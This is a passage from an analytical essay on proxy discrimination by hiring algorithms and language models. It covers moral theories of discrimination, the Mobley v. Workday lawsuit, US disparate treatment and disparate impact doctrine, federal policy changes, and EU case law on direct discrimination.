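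Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone worse because of a trait is discrimination only if the trait is socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people treat each other across many areas of life. Race and sex are salient in this sense, unlike eye colour and star signs. Being white is as salient as being Black, so someone who misses an interview for being white has suffered discrimination. On the rival view, the trait must mark out a disadvantaged group, such as one with a history of mistreatment or a place near the bottom of society, so the white applicant has not suffered discrimination.

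The asymmetrical view fits how many people use the terms sex and race discrimination, by which they usually mean the treatment of women or Black people. But it seems to count too many things as discrimination. People with low intelligence are often poor, yet few would say that a university discriminates against them by using an entrance exam. The view also has trouble with people who belong to several groups. If a model passes over a Black man for a white woman because it favours women, he belongs to a disadvantaged group but has lost out for being a man. A defender can consistently reply that only his sex is relevant here, so he has no complaint of discrimination, but that conclusion seems strange.

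The symmetrical view seems better as a definition, partly because it lets us say that the model discriminates against white applicants without settling how wrong that is. On the harm view, this discrimination is less serious than the same difference in treatment in the other direction, because it usually falls on people who are better off and doesn't add to a long pattern of disadvantage. Eidelson's concern with patterned inequality could even count in favour of the model's preference, if the extra interviews led to jobs that reduced inequality between the groups. Gao and colleagues are stricter, holding that a systematic preference in either direction fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

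An employer who adopts affirmative action can say whom the policy is meant to help and why, and others can challenge those reasons. No employer chose the preferences in these tests. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, they appeared when someone added a page about company culture, despite an explicit instruction not to consider race. The preferences also don't reliably help the people affirmative action would be meant to help. In Törnberg's tests, the models slightly favored applicants with Black names but rated them less self-disciplined, and the penalty for writing in African American English was ten times as large as the advantage from a Black name.

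## Mobley v. Workday and the law on proxies

Researchers can send a language model the same application under two names and compare the answers, but a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, was rejected more than a hundred times by employers that used Workday's recruiting software. He sued Workday in February 2023. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against him. The rulings so far are mostly about what kind of discrimination he may try to prove and whom he may sue for it, which makes the case a useful guide to how American law handles proxies.

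### A hundred rejections

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised Mobley's allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and he says he was qualified for them. One, at Hewlett Packard, had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. Some employers also asked for a personality test, and he says people with anxiety or depression tend to do worse on these tests. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

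The rejection at 1:50 suggests that a machine turned him down, but it doesn't show why. Software that rejects everyone without a required certificate could have done the same. The number of rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that average chance, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. But people who get an offer usually stop applying, so those who have sent 100 applications tend to have worse chances than average, for many reasons. If their chance were 2 per cent each time, about 13 per cent of them would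 be rejected all 100 times.

In January 2024 Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he had not shown why a software company should count as an employer, or which of its practices had caused a disparity. She let him revise it, and in July 2024 she allowed most of the new version to go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would make a plausible claim.

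### Whether a software company can be liable

Workday argued that it sells software and doesn't hire anyone for its customers. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, covers "any agent" of an employer as well as the employer. Lin held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, its customers had given it the job of rejecting applicants, even though it used a program to do so.

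Not every software company would qualify. If an employer sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet has taken no part in the decision. Lin contrasted this with a vendor that deliberately, and without telling its customers, sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know about the screening, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

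Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself and Workday had only screened him.

### Knowing and intending

Disparate treatment, roughly the American equivalent of direct discrimination, requires intent. Lin accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have inferred Mobley's race and age from his résumé, which listed Morehouse and a graduation year of 1995, but she still dismissed his disparate treatment claim. He argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under binding precedent, knowing about an effect is different from intending it.

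The Supreme Court drew that distinction for constitutional cases in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on the exam for one job but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, and the legislators must have known that the rule would favor men. The Court held that Feeney had to show more than this knowledge. She had to show that the legislators chose the rule at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women.

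In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), which Lin cites, the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to age. A company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he reached the ten years' service that would have made his pension rights permanent. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Court held that acting on someone's years of service isn't the same as acting on his age. It would be age discrimination if the employer assumed that people with pensions were old and fired them for that reason. In disparate treatment cases, a feature is therefore a proxy only if somebody uses it to stand in for a protected trait, which is close to the intention view of proxies.

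The law therefore draws an odd line between using sex openly and using it through proxies. The Los Angeles pension department discriminated because it used sex openly, although it had nothing against women. If a developer deletes sex from the inputs and the model reconstructs it from other features, an applicant has no disparate treatment claim unless she can show that someone wanted this to happen. A developer who discovers the reconstruction and keeps the model because it is accurate may still be safe from that claim, because under *Feeney* he acts in spite of the effect rather than because of it.

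Lin said that Mobley could ask to restore the claim if evidence of intent turned up. Mobley would also need evidence about how Workday's own tools treat Morehouse graduates. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, open language models favoured candidates with links to Morehouse, so a model can recognise the college without marking candidates down for it.

### Unequal results without intent

Mobley's disparate impact claims survived because such claims require no proof of intent. The Supreme Court first recognized this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Until 1965 the company had kept Black workers at one of its North Carolina power stations in the lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect, the company began to require a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high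 school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the change continued to do these jobs well. The Court ruled against the requirements because they excluded Black workers and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the job.

Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff has to identify a practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with a smaller disparity.

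Under this test Mobley has to show that Workday's tools reject Black applicants disproportionately, but not that Morehouse or any other feature is a proxy for race. Lin thought his allegations about the rejections, their timing and the biased training data made disproportionate rejection plausible. She also mentioned the research he had cited on biased algorithms, including Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. That seems enough to let him look for evidence, but Amazon's tool was a prototype that marked down women, so we can infer very little from it about how Workday's product treats Black men.

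Proxies could survive a legal challenge at the justification stage. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in 2016 that an employer may be able to defend a model simply because it predicts performance. If a court treats accuracy as sufficient proof of business necessity, the most predictive proxies will be the easiest to defend, even those that predict performance only because they reveal race. The plaintiff's case would then depend mainly on proposing a less discriminatory alternative, which is very hard to do without access to the model and its data.

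The defence is easier still for age claims, because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act requires an employer to show only a reasonable factor other than age, not a business necessity. Federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have also held that job applicants, unlike existing employees, can't bring disparate impact claims under this law. Lin disagreed with them in 2024 and again in March 2026, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the question to an appeals court early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The largest part of the case may therefore depend on a question that a higher court could later decide differently.

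### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other people over forty whom employers had turned down through Workday, so that they could join the age claim. More than 15,000 have joined. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, points out that the bar at this first step is low and that judges look at the evidence more closely later. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. Proskauer, another law firm, explains that Lin thought this didn't matter yet because the applicants all alleged the same injury, that they had been "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates".

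Three more plaintiffs joined the suit and added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's discrimination law. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the California claims because the plaintiffs had not explained what their rejections had to do with California. She also dismissed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing doubted that a screening tool could detect either condition.

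Lin revived both claims in June, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools at its California headquarters, and Lin held that this was a sufficient connection to the state even for applicants who live elsewhere. Under California law an agent is liable for its own part in a discriminatory decision, whether or not the employer is liable too. Hughes alleged that hiring tools can pick up "proxy indicators of illness", such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin let her pursue this, but struck out another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

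Hughes's allegation shows how much the kind of proxy matters. Medical leave reveals illness almost by definition, but an unexplained eight-month gap is only weak evidence of it, since people also take time off to study, look after children or search for work. A tool that penalised every gap might still burden people who have been ill more than others, but it would be much harder to say that the tool had inferred her illness.

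Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if this is true of the inputs, it doesn't rule out disparate impact, for the same reason that a blind insurance model can charge men more. The company also said that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs can't check this claim against the bias-testing data, because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege covers it. Workday's lawyers had curated the data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. A company has good reason to want confidential legal advice about a possible problem, but outsiders should give little weight to its public assurances about tests it can keep secret.

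In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments, which are not findings by the court. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, one measures how well an application matches the job, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built these features, the features learned from different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused any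 disparity.

The differences between employers are more than a technicality. Suppose one employer invites half of all its applicants to interview and another invites a tenth, and neither treats Black and white applicants differently:

| | White applicants | White invited | Black applicants | Black invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with many places | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Employer with few places | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
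| Both together | 1,000 | 420 | 1,000 | 180 |

When the data are pooled, white applicants have a 42 per cent chance of an interview and Black applicants 18 per cent, although race makes no difference within any of the groups pooled. Pooling can also hide a real disparity. The plaintiffs need an analysis that compares applicants for similar jobs and isolates the software's effect.

Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them. They would report rejections by both kinds of employer even if the software had made rejection much more likely. Testing the software's effect would require comparing all the applicants, including those who got interviews.

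Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she refuses to let the plaintiffs sue as a group, each of them will have to prove a case separately, which few rejected applicants could afford. Her refusal wouldn't mean that the software is fair.

### The federal government's retreat

When Workday moved to dismiss Mobley's revised complaint in 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, supported Mobley and cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms. That guidance is no longer available. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

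The order argues that disparate impact makes unequal results look unlawful even where everyone had the same opportunity, and so pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid being sued. This overstates the law, because an employer can defend a practice that the job requires. The worry about incentives is more serious. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates had scored high enough. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them. The city had feared a disparate impact suit but lacked strong evidence that it would have lost one.

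The agencies followed the order. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close the disparate impact complaints it was still investigating. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, a part of the 1964 Act that covers organisations with federal funding. The Title VI change has a larger effect, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private people can't sue for disparate impact under Title VI, so nobody else can enforce it when the government stops. Private people can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, because Congress put it into the statute and a president can't repeal a statute by executive order.

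Mobley's suit can therefore continue, but without the EEOC's help. The agency can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court, whereas Mobley had to persuade a judge that his claim was plausible before he could see any. Losing that help is a considerable disadvantage in cases about algorithms, because applicants usually don't know which tool screened them or how it treated other applicants.

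### Neutral criteria chosen to increase diversity

While the government was giving up disparate impact, it was extending the idea of a proxy. In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance for organisations that receive federal money, with a section on "unlawful proxies". Under the guidance, a criterion that doesn't mention race or sex can be an unlawful proxy if an organisation selects it because it correlates with one of those traits, or uses it to advantage or disadvantage people with that trait. The examples include asking applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome, if the purpose is to favour some racial groups, and recruiting in particular places or institutions mainly because of who lives or studies there.

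This is the *Feeney* test, applied to people who want more diversity. If an employer recruits at Morehouse because most of its students are Black, it may be using an unlawful proxy under the guidance. If the employer's screening tool marks down Morehouse graduates without anyone intending it, this is not a proxy in the same sense, and the federal agencies no longer pursue its effects. Applicants can still sue over it, as Mobley has.

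Lawyers had argued about this use of neutral criteria for decades, mainly in education. In 1997 Texas guaranteed places at its public universities to students in the top tenth of every high school, partly because a court had barred the universities from considering race. Many of the schools were mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or mostly white, so the rule was likely to admit a mixed group. Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor, argued that courts should be as suspicious of such a plan as of an open racial preference. If legislators adopt a rule because of its racial effects, it meets *Feeney*'s definition of intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court also refuses to apply a gentler standard to racial classifications meant to help, so in his view good intentions shouldn't exempt the plan from the same suspicion.

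The legal scholar Sonja Starr separates the government's ends from its means. A state can want a racially mixed university and pursue it with rules that treat every applicant alike. Under the Texas rule, a white student in the top tenth of her class gets a place on the same terms as a Black one. Starr warns that if a racial goal were enough to condemn a neutral rule, many ordinary attempts to reduce racial disparities would become suspect. A city that opened a clinic in a neighbourhood because Black residents there were dying younger would have acted because of race in Fitzpatrick's sense.

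Hellman's account of proxies points the same way, since she denies that a university's preference for applicants whose parents have no degree is a proxy for race. Fitzpatrick could answer that places are limited, so some student loses one because the university wanted a different racial mix. That is true, but the same student might have lost her place under the same rule if the university had adopted it to help poor families. She would have to explain why the university's motive gives her a complaint when the rule and its result are unchanged. On *Feeney*'s reasoning, the motive does give her one. That position is consistent, but it makes it hard to see why an applicant whom a careless employer excludes should have a weaker complaint.

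In the best-known recent case, a federal appeals court sided with Starr and Hellman. A selective high school in Virginia had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students at each middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73 to 54 per cent. The court upheld the policy in 2023, partly because Asian American applicants still received a larger share of the offers than of the applications. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024, with two justices dissenting, so the question remains unsettled nationally.

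### Direct discrimination in Europe

European Union law puts less weight on intent than US law does, and more on whether discrimination is direct or indirect. A rule that discriminates indirectly is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination usually can't be justified, apart from narrow exceptions listed in the legislation and a broader one for age. An employer can't defend direct discrimination by showing that the prediction was accurate or that the alternative cost more.

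European judges have long treated the use of some proxies as direct discrimination. In 1990 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. It didn't matter that most women who apply for jobs aren't pregnant. Having attended a women's college is a similar proxy, since it applies only to women but not to most of them.

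Weerts, Binns and their co-authors apply this reasoning to algorithms. They distinguish a feature's capacity to act as a proxy from a model's use of it, and argue that a model discriminates directly if it relies on a feature that is inextricably linked to a protected trait, even if nobody designed it to or knows that it does. Amazon's penalty for women's colleges would plausibly be direct discrimination, and a European employer could not have defended it on grounds of accuracy. By the same logic, a penalty for Morehouse would be direct discrimination against men. It is less clear whether it would also be direct race discrimination, because students don't have to be Black to attend.

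Links that are strong but not perfect are harder to classify. If a model combines fifty features and identifies women correctly 99 times in 100, it would be strange to let the employer justify the result only because of the hundredth case. But a court that accepts 99 per cent will have to decide whether 90 or 80 is enough, and if the threshold is low enough, using almost any useful feature becomes direct discrimination. The argument for treating a proxy as direct discrimination is strongest where the link follows from what the feature is, as with pregnancy, and weakest where it is a statistical pattern that might not last.

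The Court of Justice has been inconsistent on ethnic origin. In Bulgaria an electricity company hung the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground because it suspected people there of tampering with them. In 2015 the Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the residents. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the Court allowed her to rely on the law too. Mara's neighbours from the majority could presumably do the same if the bank had avoided their district because of the minority. Two years later the Court was much more cautious when a Danish lender had asked a customer born outside the EU for extra proof of identity. It held that a country of birth isn't enough to establish someone's ethnic origin.

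A more recent Danish case, C-417/23, combined the two lines of reasoning. Denmark classifies deprived housing areas by unemployment, crime, education and income. If more than half of the residents are also immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants, stricter rules apply. Once an area has been on the list for several years, its housing association has to reduce family social housing to 40 per cent of the homes there, and tenants can lose their leases. Equally poor areas with fewer "non-Western" residents are exempt from these rules. Denmark maintained that the category wasn't about ethnic origin, but the Court's adviser, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, concluded in February 2025 that the law discriminated directly.

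The Court's judgment of December 2025 was less definite. It held that the law may amount to direct discrimination, but left the Danish court to decide whether the criterion treats residents worse because of their ethnic origin. If it doesn't, the Danish court has to consider indirect discrimination, and whether the aim of integration justifies the threat to people's homes. "Non-Western" covers people from dozens of countries, but its imprecision as a label for any particular ethnic group would be a poor reason to excuse the law, since disadvantaging everyone outside one's own ethnic group is no less discriminatory when those people have little in common.

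### The moral accounts behind the tests

*Feeney*'s test resembles the disrespect view of wrongful discrimination, since both depend on the state of mind of the people responsible. But the legal test is narrower than Eidelson's account. Suppose the Massachusetts legislators knew what the veterans' preference would do to women's careers and gave it no weight. On Eidelson's account, they disrespected women, because indifference is one way of discounting their interests. Under *Feeney*, they acted only "in spite of" the effect, and so did nothing legally wrong. The same applies to a vendor that ignores warnings about its software.

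Disparate impact is closer to the harm view and to Eidelson's separate concern about patterned inequality. It is based on results for groups, requires no bad motive and allows an employer to justify the practice, as one would expect if the wrong is pro tanto. *Griggs* also partly reflects Hellman's principle against compounding injustice. The Court noted that Black workers in North Carolina had received an inferior education in segregated schools, and it objected to neutral rules that would "freeze" the effects of earlier discrimination by employers. But the modern test applies regardless of how a disparity arose, even if its history is innocent, which fits Eidelson's view better than Hellman's.

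The European rule on direct discrimination reads "because" causally but limits which causes count. Treating pregnancy as sex fits Hellman's view that a feature is a proxy when using it expresses much the same thing as using the trait itself. In the Bulgarian case, the Court also mentioned that the high meters were offensive and stigmatising. Weerts and co-authors rely instead on how strongly the feature is linked to the trait, so their test could catch the combinations of innocent-looking verbs that Hellman's misses.

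The Justice Department's guidance on proxies is harder to match to a moral account. An employer who recruits at Morehouse to meet more Black candidates need not think less of anyone else, and hardly demeans the people he meets elsewhere. On the harm view, what other candidates lose must be weighed against what the new ones gain. The guidance fits best with the principle that nobody should choose a rule with race in mind, whatever the rule does. Anyone who accepts that principle must also apply it to remedies for proxy discrimination, because a developer who searches for a model that rejects fewer Black applicants is also choosing with race in mind.
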